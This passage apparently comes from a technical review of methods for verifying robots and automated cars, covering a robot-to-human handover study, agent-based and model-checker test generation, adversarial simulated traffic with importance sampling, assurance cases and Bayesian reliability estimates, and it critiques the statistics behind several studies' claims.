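The cause was that the model had the sensors take new readings while the robot waited, and treated each reading as right or wrong independently of the last. At the measured error rates, the pressure and location sensors are both right about 90 per cent of the time, so four failures in a row would happen only about once in 10,000 handovers. A robot that waited would therefore almost always get the readings it needed.

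But the team had measured errors per handover, not per reading. A volunteer who pulls too gently will probably keep doing so, which makes the next reading likely to be wrong too. When the researchers limited each sensor in the model to one reading per handover, the success rate fell to 90.0 per cent. It fell to 88.2 per cent when they included the 2 per cent of handovers in which the robot dropped the object, and to 88.0 per cent when they also included a rare software crash.

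The Markov chain analysis of TaxiNet also treated errors as independent. In the handover study, the predicted failure rate was about one in 220,000 or one in ten, depending on whether this assumption was made.

### How much the final agreement proves

The team also gave the simulator more realistic weights and materials and made its cameras occasionally lose the object. They lowered the weakest pull from 5 newtons to 1 by trial and error, until the pressure sensor failed about as often as in the trials. After these changes, 439 of 500 simulated handovers succeeded, or 87.8 per cent. Webster and colleagues summarise the three results as 87.9 per cent, plus or minus 0.1.

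That margin is far too narrow, because with 100 trials the true success rate could be from about 80 to 93 per cent. The range could be wider still for other people, since individual volunteers succeeded in six to ten of their ten trials.

The three results are also not independent. PRISM's final answer is simply

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880,

where the factors are the chances that the pressure sensor, the location sensor, the gripper and the software work. The first three come from the same trials that the answer is supposed to corroborate. The agreement shows that the listed faults account for the failures in the trials, which is useful to know, but it adds little evidence that the true rate is 88 per cent. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the trials alone would have given a similar figure. A stronger test would have been to fit the models to five of the volunteers and predict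 the results of the other five.

The comparison was more useful for finding faults. In one of the 500 simulations, the control code crashed because it couldn't connect to the motion planner in time and had no code to handle that error. If the real robot crashes equally often, 100 trials on it would have about an 82 per cent chance of missing the fault. Webster and colleagues note that the crash may never occur on the real robot, because the simulation puts a different load on the computer.

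### Agreement that missed the main safety question

The team also checked seven other requirements but did not try to reconcile the results. In the table, "439 of 500" means that the robot met the requirement in 439 of the 500 tests that checked it.

| Requirement | PRISM | Simulation | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover succeeds | 88.0% | 439 of 500 | 88 of 100 |
| No release if the person isn't ready | 100% | 53 of 53 | Never checked |
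| Release if the person is ready | 88.0% | 446 of 446 | 88 of 98 |
| Decision within the time limit | 100% | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
| Robot always releases, refuses or times out | 99.8% | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
| Hand doesn't close when the person is too near | Not modelled | 500 of 500 | 25 of 25 |
| Robot starts at restricted speed | Not modelled | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
| Hand stays below 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | Not modelled | Never checked | 90 of 90 |

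Several disagreements come from how the researchers translated the requirements. In the simulation, BERT 2 seemed to release the object to every person who was ready because the checking program counted people as ready only if the sensors detected that they were. This excluded every handover in which a sensor missed a ready person. PRISM measured the time limit only from the point when all three sensor checks had succeeded, so a crash before then didn't count as a violation.

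The methods also made up for each other's gaps. The PRISM model did not include speeds or distances, but both the simulation and the trials showed that the robot started too fast. Real people often came within 10 centimetres of the robot, which the simulated person never did.

The most serious gap is in the second row. The task depends on the robot holding on until the person is ready, but none of the three methods tested whether BERT 2 might mistake an unready person for a ready one. In both PRISM and the simulation, the robot always held on until the person was ready. However, the modelled person was always ready, and the team set the rate of false alarms, in which a sensor reports readiness that isn't there, to zero because they had seen none in the trials. They couldn't have seen any, because every volunteer was ready every time. The simulation again took readiness from the sensors, so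 it didn't test whether they were right.

Webster and colleagues warn that using a single formal model for both model checking and testing exposes both methods to the same errors, and they cite a robot navigation study whose researchers built the simulator and the formal model independently. In the handover study, the three methods used different models, but the same team interpreted the requirements and chose to study cooperative, attentive people, a choice that more runs of any method wouldn't have corrected.

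### Agents that play the person

Testing other behaviour requires simulated people who look away, ask for several table legs or give up halfway. Choosing their actions at random works poorly, because BERT 2 releases a leg only after the right actions in the right order.

In *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions* (2016), Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder instead used belief-desire-intention agents. Such an agent has beliefs about its situation, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has chosen). A programmer writes the plans and the conditions for each. For example, an agent that believes it is bored carries out its plan for abandoning the handover.

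The tests come from a small model in which agents represent the person, the sensors and the robot's own code:

1. A supervising agent selects some of 38 possible beliefs, such as how many legs the person wants, and gives them to the other agents.
2. The agents act out the task, which takes less than five seconds, and a program records the sequence of actions.
3. The program fills in details such as waiting times and head positions at random, within permitted ranges.
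4. A simulated person performs the actions in Gazebo while the robot's real control code responds.

There are 2³⁸, or about 275 billion, possible sets of beliefs. A Q-learning agent, of the kind described at the start, learned which sets to select. It received a reward of 100 when the agents used as many of their plans as possible, smaller rewards for coming close, and a penalty of 100 for poor coverage.

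The learner learned only which beliefs to select. People wrote all the plans, so it couldn't produce a new way for a person to behave. It also received no reward for making the robot fail, and it finished learning before the Gazebo tests began.

The researchers compared the learned selection with three alternatives:

| Choice of tests | Tests | Tests that checked release to a ready person | Tests in which the hand closed too near the person |
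|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs selected by hand | 138 | 91 | 12 |
| Beliefs selected at random from six groups | 100 | 7 | 10 |
| Beliefs selected by learning | 134 | 24 | 11 |
| Random actions without agents | 100 | 1 | 20 |

All three sets of agent-based tests reached the highest code coverage, running as much of the robot's program as any test did. Araiza-Illan and colleagues conclude that learning clearly outperforms existing approaches in coverage, variety and automation. The automation is a real advantage, since three hours of learning replaced specifying 130 sets of beliefs by hand. But the learned tests checked release to a ready person much less often than the hand-picked ones did. The hand closed too near the person most often under random actions, and the only other violation, a leg released too slowly, came from a hand-picked test.

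The agent may also have stopped learning too early. The researchers report that its estimates converged after about 300 rounds. But they reduced the learning rate by a tenth every round, so it was below one millionth after 110 rounds. From then on the estimates could hardly change, whatever the agent experienced, so their convergence doesn't show that the agent had found the best beliefs.

All four test sets caused the robot's hand to close too near the person, which never happened in the 500 cooperative handovers that Webster and colleagues simulated. The two studies may have used different versions of the code, but the contrast suggests that the choice of human behaviour matters more than the number of tests.

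### Agents compared with a model checker

A model checker can also generate tests. An engineer describes a desired event, such as the robot releasing a leg, and asks the checker for a run of the model in which the event occurs. Removing the robot's actions from that run leaves instructions for the simulated person.

The same three researchers, Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, in *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (2016), compared this method with belief-desire-intention agents and random actions. The model checker was UPPAAL, which handles models with clocks, and people constrained the agents' beliefs by hand, without learning. Each method produced 160 tests of the table-assembly robot:

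| | Random actions | Model checker | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to write the model | – | 10.5 hours | 6 hours |
| Time to generate one test | – | 0.001 to 33 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Violations: decision within the time limit | 4 | 50 | 16 |
| Violations: release to a ready person | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Violations: no release to an unready person | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Violations: hand closing too near | 31 | 2 | 4 |

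The agents were quicker to write, and their tests ran up to 92 per cent of the control code. Both model-based methods produced 24 tests in which the person asked for four legs and was ready for at least one of them, and random actions produced none.

Araiza-Illan and colleagues call the agents the most effective method because only the agents' tests produced violations of the rule against releasing a leg to an unready person. They attribute the two violations to the robot failing to decide in time. Two cases are weak evidence of an advantage. The agents' tests checked this rule 65 times and the model checker's 97 times. If two violations fell at random among those 162 tests, both would be in the agents' set about one time in six. The model checker's tests also produced violations of the first two requirements much more often than the agents' tests did.

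In a second task, a robot brought food and did chores in a flat with a small dog. All three methods found violations of every requirement, often because the robot hit the dog and fell over. When a robot fails this easily, the choice of test generator makes little difference to finding violations. The agents again ran the most code, 86 per cent, and took 3 hours to write, compared with 5.5 hours for the model checker's automata.

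In the driving tests by Chance and colleagues, the hand-written agents were pedestrians that, unlike the handover agents, reacted while the simulation was running. In one version, every pedestrian crossed when the car came within a set distance. In another, only the nearest one crossed, which looked more natural.

The car drove straight ahead at 9 m/s and never braked. A test succeeded if someone stepped out between 1.33 and 2.33 seconds ahead of the car, late enough to be dangerous but early enough for a braking car to stop. The agents' two-to-one advantage over random generation therefore measures how often they created this situation, not how many faults they found.

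### Five robots and a fire exit

*A Multi-Level Corroborative Approach for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) extended corroborative verification to groups of robots. In its example, five robots search a cloakroom for carriers, the platforms that hold people's belongings, and take them to a deposit area. No robot may enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and only one at a time may enter the amber zone around it.

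The team ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, 10 in a more detailed one based on Gazebo, and 5 with real robots. They built their PRISM models from the simulation data by averaging over the trials and sorting each activity's probabilities into five levels.

All the methods showed robots entering the red zone, but this is not a demanding test of the approach, because the robots wandered at random and nothing in their described behaviour kept them away from the exit. The PRISM models summarised the simulators' results, so they couldn't serve as an independent check on the simulators. They were more useful for showing that robots in the simple simulator spent more time avoiding obstacles than doing their tasks, which could leave them stuck.

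The detailed simulator and the real robots disagreed considerably about how long the zones were occupied during a 200-second trial:

| Situation | Detailed simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute the differences to the robots' random movement and to small simulation errors that build up. They think the gap might narrow over many trials, but say that running enough physical trials to find out would be too expensive. Random variation could explain some of the gap, but the real robots' times were higher in all three rows, so the simulator may also have a systematic error. Unlike the handover team, they didn't trace the gap to its cause.

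Webster and colleagues relied on BERT 2's own sensing for speeds and distances, and recommended separate instruments for real safety checks. Abeywickrama and colleagues tracked the swarm with external cameras, so a robot that misjudged its own position couldn't distort the result. But the cameras sometimes lost robots that were underneath carriers, once for almost 23 seconds.

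## Road vehicles: formally specified scenarios and learned adversarial traffic

Unlike a handover robot, which deals with one person at a time, an automated car deals with many other drivers, who rarely do anything dangerous. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the crash rate for average drivers in the United States as about one crash every 530,000 miles. Developers would need hundreds of millions of miles of ordinary driving to show that an automated car does as well, so they have to choose their tests. Formal methods can work out which traffic situations to try, and reinforcement learning can train the surrounding traffic to create dangerous situations more often.

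### Asking a model checker for a traffic situation

A model checker can generate road tests much as it did for the handover robot. Engineers have it try to prove that a certain traffic situation never happens, and if the situation is possible, the counterexample describes how to bring it about. *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework* (Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, 2025) uses this method to generate highway tests. VIVAS began as a project for the European Space Agency.

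Their abstract model has three cars on three lanes and advances in one-second steps. The car under test stays in the middle lane at a cruising speed of 5 m/s, because none of the driving programs they tested goes faster. The other two may accelerate, brake and change lanes freely within physical limits, but cars in the same lane must stay more than 7 metres apart.

A scenario fixes where the other two cars are at two moments. Each can be in one of eight cells around the car under test, which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations, and the researchers selected 144. For each one they gave the model checker a claim of the form

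never (car 1 in A₁ and car 2 in A₂, and later car 1 in B₁ and car 2 in B₂).

The checker refuted it with a second-by-second list of positions and speeds. This took less than 1,000 seconds for 142 of the scenarios and up to 1,300 seconds for the other two.

A program then turned each list into scripts for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Four kinds of weather and three starting positions brought the total to 1,728 runs for each driving program. The four driving programs came from CARLA's public leaderboard and use machine learning for perception and planning. At 5 to 10 minutes a run, all the runs would take 24 to 48 days on one machine. A monitor checked each recording to see whether the planned situation had occurred and whether the car had hit a car in front of it.

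| Driving program | Runs with a crash | Runs that missed the destination | Runs that matched the plan | Crashes in matching runs | Scenarios reached at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 253 | 229 | 816 | 81 | 90 of 144 |
| TF++ | 228 | 230 | 610 | 85 | 86 of 144 |
| LAV | 222 | 743 | 231 | 18 | 35 of 144 |
| TCP | 19 | 1,020 | 235 | 1 | 64 of 144 |

TCP rarely crashed because it stopped whenever another car came near in the next lane, and it failed to reach its destination in 59 per cent of runs.

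Even with Interfuser, fewer than half of the runs produced the planned situation. The other cars follow fixed scripts, so they end up in the wrong cells if the car under test drives a little faster or slower than it does in the model. The model also limits braking to 4.6 m/s², a rough average from the literature, while some cars in CARLA braked at up to 15 m/s².

The other cars' starting positions mattered much more than the weather. Of Interfuser's 253 crashes, 160 happened when the other cars started 4 metres (about one car length) behind it and so cut in more closely. It crashed 69 times in clear weather at noon and 62 times in rain at night.

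Some of these crashes may have been unavoidable, because the CARLA scripts don't enforce the abstract model's 7-metre rule. In one crash that Goyal and colleagues examine, a car cuts in at close range from the right and hits Interfuser's car. Interfuser reacted badly, still pressing the accelerator after the other car had entered its lane, but it is unclear whether prompt braking would have prevented the crash.

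The model checker proved only that each planned situation can occur in the abstract model, so there is no proof about the vehicle itself. Goyal and colleagues didn't try to make the model cover everything the real driving program might do, which they consider extremely difficult for components that rely heavily on machine learning. They didn't need to, because the model only generates tests, and the monitor checks each run without relying on the model's description of the driving program.

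*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) also generates simulated road tests from formal descriptions and monitors the runs. It uses answer set programming, a kind of logic programming that searches for solutions to a list of constraints.

### Tests that a correct car can pass

*Formal Methods for Test and Evaluation*, a doctoral thesis (Graebener, 2024), requires tests to be passable, because failing an impossible test reveals nothing about the car. Engineers write two objectives in temporal logic, one for the system, such as reaching a destination, and one for the test, such as making the system wait for a pedestrian. The test environment must leave the system a way to reach its destination, and every run in which the system reaches it must also fulfil the test objective.

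Suppose a car can reach a car park by a road with a pedestrian crossing or by an empty road. A test of how the car handles the crossing has to block the empty road and leave the other open. Graebener's method removes connections from a graph of all possible runs until every remaining route to the destination goes through the test objective. Fixed obstacles or a moving test agent then block the removed connections. The problem is NP-hard, so the computation can become very slow for large graphs.

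Another part of the thesis combines Monte Carlo tree search, which Lee and colleagues used for ACAS X, with winning sets. A winning set contains the states from which an objective can still be achieved, so a search that stays inside it can't make the test impossible. In one simulated example, a car has to wait first for another car and then for a pedestrian, and passing the test shows that it detected both.

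The guarantee is that, in a discrete model of the possible moves, the planned test can be passed and exercises what the engineers intended. Engineers still have to run the test to find out whether the vehicle passes.

Gu and Enoiu (2023), in *Model-Based Policy Synthesis and Test-Case Generation for Autonomous Systems*, verify an autonomous system's policy and test the controller that carries it out. The upper level of their framework computes the policy, and model checking guarantees that it is correct in the model. They consider the lower-level controller extremely difficult to verify because the motion is often nonlinear and the surroundings can change the result of an action. Reinforcement learning generates the test cases for the controller, and model checking ensures that each one follows the policy. Both levels use Uppaal Stratego, a tool that combines model checking with the computation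 of policies.

### From the simulator to a test track

A simulated crash is most useful if the real car fails in the same situation. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked this at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They used a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform and a car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They described the scenario in Scenic and ran the simulations with VerifAI, as in the TaxiNet tests.

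The car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The simulations vary when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. The specification requires the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. Of 1,294 randomly sampled simulations, 2 per cent violated it.

Fremont and colleagues then chose seven cases and ran each between two and five times on the track:

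| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Pass, but close to failures | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clear pass | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Scenarios that failed in simulation therefore also failed in 62.5 per cent of their track runs, including one collision with the dummy, and scenarios that passed in simulation also passed in 93.3 per cent of theirs. These percentages are very uncertain because there were so few runs. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95 per cent interval is 24 to 91 per cent for the failures and 68 to nearly 100 per cent for the passes.

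Even so, the simulations helped to choose good tests. If only 2 per cent of randomly chosen track runs were unsafe, eight runs would have about a 15 per cent chance of including at least one unsafe run. Track testing also takes a lot of labour, since eight people needed half a day just to set up and calibrate the equipment.

Individual track runs often differed greatly from their simulations. In one case the simulated car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but the real one once came within 1.94 metres. In another, the closest distance varied from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs. Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the pedestrian dummy by hand after a countdown.

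To find out how much of the difference between track and simulation came from the simulator, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs again using the timings measured on the track. They compared the paths using the Skorokhod metric, which gives the worst deviation between two runs and here counts one metre the same as one second. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11. Five simulations with identical settings differed from one another by 1 to 4 because the driving software or its connection to the simulator was not fully repeatable.

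If this deviation had a small enough limit, a guarantee would carry over from simulation to reality. Leaving timing aside, if the real car never strayed more than half a metre from its simulated path, a simulated clearance of 3 metres would guarantee a real clearance of at least 2.5 metres. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator is not accurate enough for such guarantees. They suggest preferring tests whose results vary little between simulations, because those results are more likely to recur on the track.

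The recordings also helped explain the six unsafe runs. In four, the planner kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In another, the software predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, the software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

### Estimating the rate of a rare crash

The VIVAS crashes and the track results don't show how often a car would crash in ordinary traffic. For example, Fremont and colleagues gave every hesitation time between one and three seconds the same probability, but real pedestrians may behave differently. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) calls for a firmer statistical basis for such tests.

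Importance sampling estimates a real failure rate from deliberately dangerous tests. It weights each run by its probability in natural traffic divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose a failure happens once in a million natural runs. A thousand natural runs would almost certainly contain none. A test agent now makes the failure happen in 10 per cent of runs, 100,000 times too often, so each failing run gets a weight of 0.00001. In 1,000 runs there are about 100 failures, and the estimate is

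100 × 0.00001 / 1,000 = 0.000001,

which is correct.

But suppose there is a second type of failure, ten times as likely as the first, that the agent never tries. The true rate is then 11 in a million, while the estimate is still 1 in a million. The usual 95 per cent interval, calculated from the 100 failures, is about 0.8 to 1.2 in a million, so it doesn't include the true rate.

To avoid this, the test must give a nonzero probability to every failing run that can occur in natural traffic. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, meet this condition by mixing natural disturbances with ones centred on failures found by a learned search. Their example is an aircraft landing in gusty wind.

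Meeting the condition makes the estimate correct on average, but individual estimates can still be misleading. If one run in ten followed natural traffic, the second type of failure would appear in only about one in every thousand batches of 1,000 runs. The estimates from the other 999 batches would still be too low by a factor of about 11. In the remaining batch, the failure would have a weight of 10, and the estimate would be about 900 times too high.

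Lipkis and Agogino acknowledge that their estimates tend to be too low when the samples concentrate on one type of failure. They suggest adding ordinary random simulations, which give an upper limit on the failure rate even if none of them fails. They also warn that people can easily mistake the tiny likelihoods from adaptive stress testing for evidence that the system is safe.

### Traffic trained on the dangerous moments

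In *Nature*, Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the surrounding traffic for importance sampling. They first built a model of natural driving from large sets of recordings from Michigan. Every tenth of a second, the model gives the probability that each car will brake, accelerate or change lane.

In the test, almost all cars follow this model almost all the time. At dangerous moments, a formula called the criticality measure determines which car poses the greatest threat and which manoeuvre it should try. The measure is a cautious estimate of the chance of a crash within a short time, such as the next second. The neural network sets only the probability that the chosen car carries out the manoeuvre.

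Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly on this task because a run may contain hundreds of decisions, only a few of which affect whether there is a crash, and the learner can tell little from the reward at the end about which ones mattered. The new method, dense reinforcement learning, deletes every state in which no available manoeuvre would change the chance of a crash and joins up the remaining states, so the reward goes only to decisions that could have made a difference. Feng and colleagues proved that the deletions leave the average learning signal unchanged and never make it noisier.

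They compared the two kinds of learning on a simpler task, in which an agent controls eight cars and tries to make the automated car crash. The dense version discarded 99.3 per cent of the time steps and learned to cause more crashes, while the same algorithm trained on all the data made no progress. This is good evidence for the method, since nothing else differed.

Estimating a crash rate needs a different reward. A few crashes with large weights can make an estimate very erratic, so the reward penalises each crash by roughly the square of its weight. But an agent that learns only from its own runs can reduce the penalty by no longer causing crashes with large weights. When Feng and colleagues trained an agent this way, it caused more and more crashes, but its estimate of the crash rate was too low. They solved the problem by collecting the training data with a fixed policy that attempts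 the dangerous manoeuvre 1 per cent of the time, whatever the network has learned.

In Feng and colleagues' simulations of 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway, a test car crashed about once in 6.3 million runs with natural traffic and once in 310 with trained traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30 per cent would have taken 190 million runs with natural traffic but 91,000 with trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. This reduction is smaller than the 20,000-fold increase in the crash rate because crashes in trained traffic carry different weights in the estimate. By these figures, about 290 weighted crashes gave the same precision as 30 natural ones. On other simulated roads, including a busy German roundabout, trained traffic reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of 940 to 2,400.

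The 100,000-times speedup at the top of the paper's reported range comes from tests with a real car on two tracks. The car drove among virtual vehicles. It received their positions by radio, and a program added their images to its camera view. The researchers needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million on each with natural traffic. But they used a simplified traffic model to save time, so the crash rates are not estimates for ordinary roads.

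The speed-up also doesn't measure how much learning contributed. The published factors compare the trained traffic only with natural traffic, not with the fixed 1 per cent policy, which could serve as an importance sampler by itself.

### Missed crashes and unrealistic drivers

Feng and colleagues checked their estimates against 234 million simulations of natural traffic, and the rates of different types of crash agreed within the precision of the test. An error as large as the factor of 11 in the example would have shown up. But at the crash rate they report, those simulations contained only about 37 crashes, so a type that accounts for a few per cent of crashes could be missing from the trained traffic without anyone noticing.

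The method can also miss crashes if the criticality measure fails to flag a dangerous state, because the network then never trains on that state. Feng and colleagues suggest using reachability analysis to identify dangerous states. If a sound analysis showed that no manoeuvre from a state could lead to a crash within a chosen time, the learner could skip that state without missing any crash within that time. They leave combining proof and learning in this way to future work.

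Both the trained and the natural simulations depend on the same traffic model, so they could agree even if the model is wrong. If real drivers cut in ten times as often as in the model, crashes that begin with one cut-in get weights that are ten times too small. Feng and colleagues also modelled only the road layout and moving vehicles, leaving out conditions such as weather.

Developers can reasonably object that trained traffic behaves in ways real drivers never would. In one of the eight-car tests, three cars worked together to surround the automated car and caused a crash. The weights answer this objection well when the aim is to estimate a crash rate, because a very unlikely manoeuvre adds almost nothing to the total. They are less useful to an engineer deciding what to fix, since a crash can be likely and still be impossible to avoid. Graebener's requirement that a correct system be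 able to pass the test addresses that problem, but only in the discrete model.

### Which parts of a car have proofs

No published proof covers a complete driving system. As with TaxiNet, nobody can specify every realistic camera image, and a car on a public road meets far more varied scenes than an aircraft on a taxiway. The proof would also have to cover large neural networks in a closed loop, software that may not behave the same way twice, and the behavior of all other road users.

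Researchers have proved properties of smaller parts, such as braking rules and planners, by assuming that the positions and speeds of other vehicles are known. A typical braking rule tells a car how far to stay behind the one in front. If both travel at speed v, the follower reacts within τ seconds and brakes at b or more, and the leader never brakes harder than B, where B is at least b, the safe gap is

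vτ + v²/2b − v²/2B.

At 20 m/s, with τ = 0.5 seconds, b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the required gap is 10 + 40 − 25 = 25 metres. If the leader could brake at 15 m/s², as some cars in CARLA did, the gap would have to be 36.7 metres. The rule also does not protect against a driver who cuts in 10 metres ahead.

Proving that a planner won't cause accidents requires similar assumptions about what everyone nearby may do, for instance that other drivers obey the traffic rules. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), which Feng and colleagues cite as an example of formal methods, concerns checks on a car's plans while it is driving. Preventing a car from causing accidents is more realistic than keeping it out of every accident, since other drivers can hit a car that has nowhere to go.

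A learned search and a proof can both rely on the same mistaken assumption about other drivers. In the traffic that Feng and colleagues trained, no car brakes harder than 4 m/s². If the leader brakes no harder than that, the follower in the example needs a gap of only 2.5 metres, so the search would never find a case where a follower 3 metres behind hits the leader. A proof that assumed the same limit would also show that 3 metres is safe, but the follower would crash if the leader braked at 8 m/s².

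## Using proofs and test results in one safety argument

Engineers write an assurance case partly to state assumptions like the 4 m/s² braking limit explicitly. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) follows the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 in defining an assurance case as an auditable document that supports a top-level claim with systematic reasoning, evidence and explicit assumptions. If the claim is about safety, people usually call the document a safety case.

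### A case for emergency braking

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, work through the example of a manufacturer that must convince a regulator that its cars' automatic emergency braking is good enough. The claim is that the car stays at least a set distance from the car in front in a required share of cases, with a stated level of confidence. They split the system into three parts and give each a contract, which states what the part may assume and what it must then achieve:

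- The perception system estimates the distance to the car in front to within a given error.
- The control system brakes fully if that distance is below a danger threshold, which depends on speed.
- The brakes, when fully applied, reduce the speed by a given amount.

A machine-checked proof can then show that the three contracts together imply the claim. Each contract needs its own evidence. The control system is a short program whose contract doesn't depend on the surroundings, so engineers may be able to prove that the program meets it. They can measure the brakes separately.

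Perception is harder. The car has a radar, a laser sensor and a camera with a learned network, and it uses the median of their three readings. The radar's maker guarantees accurate readings if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser sensor's maker guarantees them if there is no rain or snow, but nobody guarantees the camera's accuracy. When both guarantees apply, at least two of the three readings are accurate. The median then equals one of those two or lies between them, so it is accurate whatever the camera reports. Engineers only have to test the conditions in which at least one guarantee doesn't apply.

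Suppose both guarantees apply in 80 per cent of driving. If 300 random tests across all conditions produce no failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. If they run all 300 tests in the other 20 per cent of conditions, also without failure, the 1 per cent limit applies only to those conditions, so the overall limit is about 0.2 per cent. In case studies of this driving system and a drone, Vin and colleagues report stronger guarantees than they got by testing the whole system with the same computing budget. The gain depends on the sensor makers' guarantees being true.

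A search that finds no counterexamples is harder to use in the safety argument. Vin and colleagues get their probabilities from ordinary simulation tests, because falsification finds violations but doesn't show how probable they are. A search can still help check an assumption behind a proof. For example, a test agent could look for a wide car for which the radar's error exceeds its guaranteed limit, and one such case would undermine the proof.

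| Evidence | What it supports | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The specification holds in the model | A wrong model or specification, or a bug in the verifier |
| Measurements of the real system | The proof's assumptions hold in practice | Conditions that nobody measured |
| Random tests that match real use | The failure rate is below some limit | Tests that don't match real use |
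| Failed search | Faults that the search would find are unlikely | Faults outside its permitted disturbances, or ones it overlooked |

### A backup system that may be perfect

Regulators often set safety limits as failure rates, but a proof supports the claim that a system never fails. Developers of critical software usually respond by presenting their use of the careful development methods that standards prescribe as evidence of a low failure rate. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, criticise this practice because nobody has shown that a particular set of precautions achieves a particular rate.

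In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider the probability that a piece of software is perfect, meaning that it will never have a safety-critical failure however long it runs. A valid proof makes perfection more probable but doesn't guarantee it, because the specification may be wrong.

The argument grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults. It was required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might be perfect.

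Let p_A be the probability that the complicated system fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does. Then

probability that both fail ≤ p_A × p_B.

Multiplying is justified because whether the backup is perfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next. It would not be justified for two systems that are both merely reliable, because some demands may be difficult for both. Two systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands can therefore fail together much more often than once in a million.

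An assessor may still have doubts that affect both systems, such as whether the engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for these:

C + p_A × p_B.

With C at 1 in 100,000, p_A at 1 in 1,000 and p_B at 1 in 100, the result is about 2 in 100,000. If better engineering reduced both p_A and p_B to 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of C. British nuclear assessors have a recommended limit of this size for claims about shared causes of failure.

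These values are plausible suggestions, not measurements. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody had experience assessing probabilities of imperfection, so they had little idea what values assessors would choose.

### Ninety per cent confidence and 3,000 tests

The same reasoning works for a single system. Suppose a proof leaves an assessor 90 per cent confident that a controller never fails, and that if it is faulty, it fails on one demand in 1,000. It then passes 3,000 independent tests. A faulty controller would do so with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the assessor's confidence that the controller never fails becomes

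0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.0497) = 99.5 per cent.

The expected failure rate is the remaining 0.55 per cent multiplied by 1 in 1,000, or about 5.5 in a million.

The assumed rate of 1 in 1,000 has no particular justification, so the next table tries others:

| Failure rate if faulty | Chance that a faulty controller passes | Confidence that it never fails | Expected failures per million demands |
|---|---|---|---|
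| 1 in 100 | Almost zero | Almost 100% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 99.5% | 5.5 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 37% | 96.1% | 13.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 90.3% | 1.0 |

Tests will almost certainly expose a faulty controller that fails often. They will probably miss one that fails very rarely, but such a fault does little harm. The least favourable rate is between these extremes, near 1 in 3,000, and gives about 13 in a million. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that a single least favourable rate also gives the lowest possible prediction of future failure-free operation, even if the assessor is unsure about the rate. The assessor therefore only has to justify the 90 per cent, and the rest can be calculated. This method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the most pessimistic result from all the prior beliefs compatible with what the assessor can justify.

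A prior that looks pessimistic can lead to a very optimistic estimate of the failure rate. Someone with no idea how often a faulty controller fails might treat every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and so expect it to fail on half of all demands. Under that prior, a faulty controller would almost never pass 3,000 tests, so passing them would reduce the expected failure rate to about 0.01 in a million, a thousandth of the cautious figure.

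The least favourable failure rate also depends on what is being estimated. A rate of 1 in 3,000 gives the worst expected failure rate, but the table shows that confidence in perfection is lower when a faulty controller would fail less often. If it would fail only once in a billion demands, 3,000 tests provide almost no evidence about whether the controller is perfect, and confidence stays at about 90 per cent. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against using the worst case for one estimate as the worst case for the other.

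For a controller that has passed 3,000 tests, a conservative estimate of the probability of handling another 3,000 demands without failure is about 97 per cent. The estimate falls towards 90 per cent as the number of future demands grows, because the proof is then the only evidence that still supports the prediction. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends such worst-case predictions.

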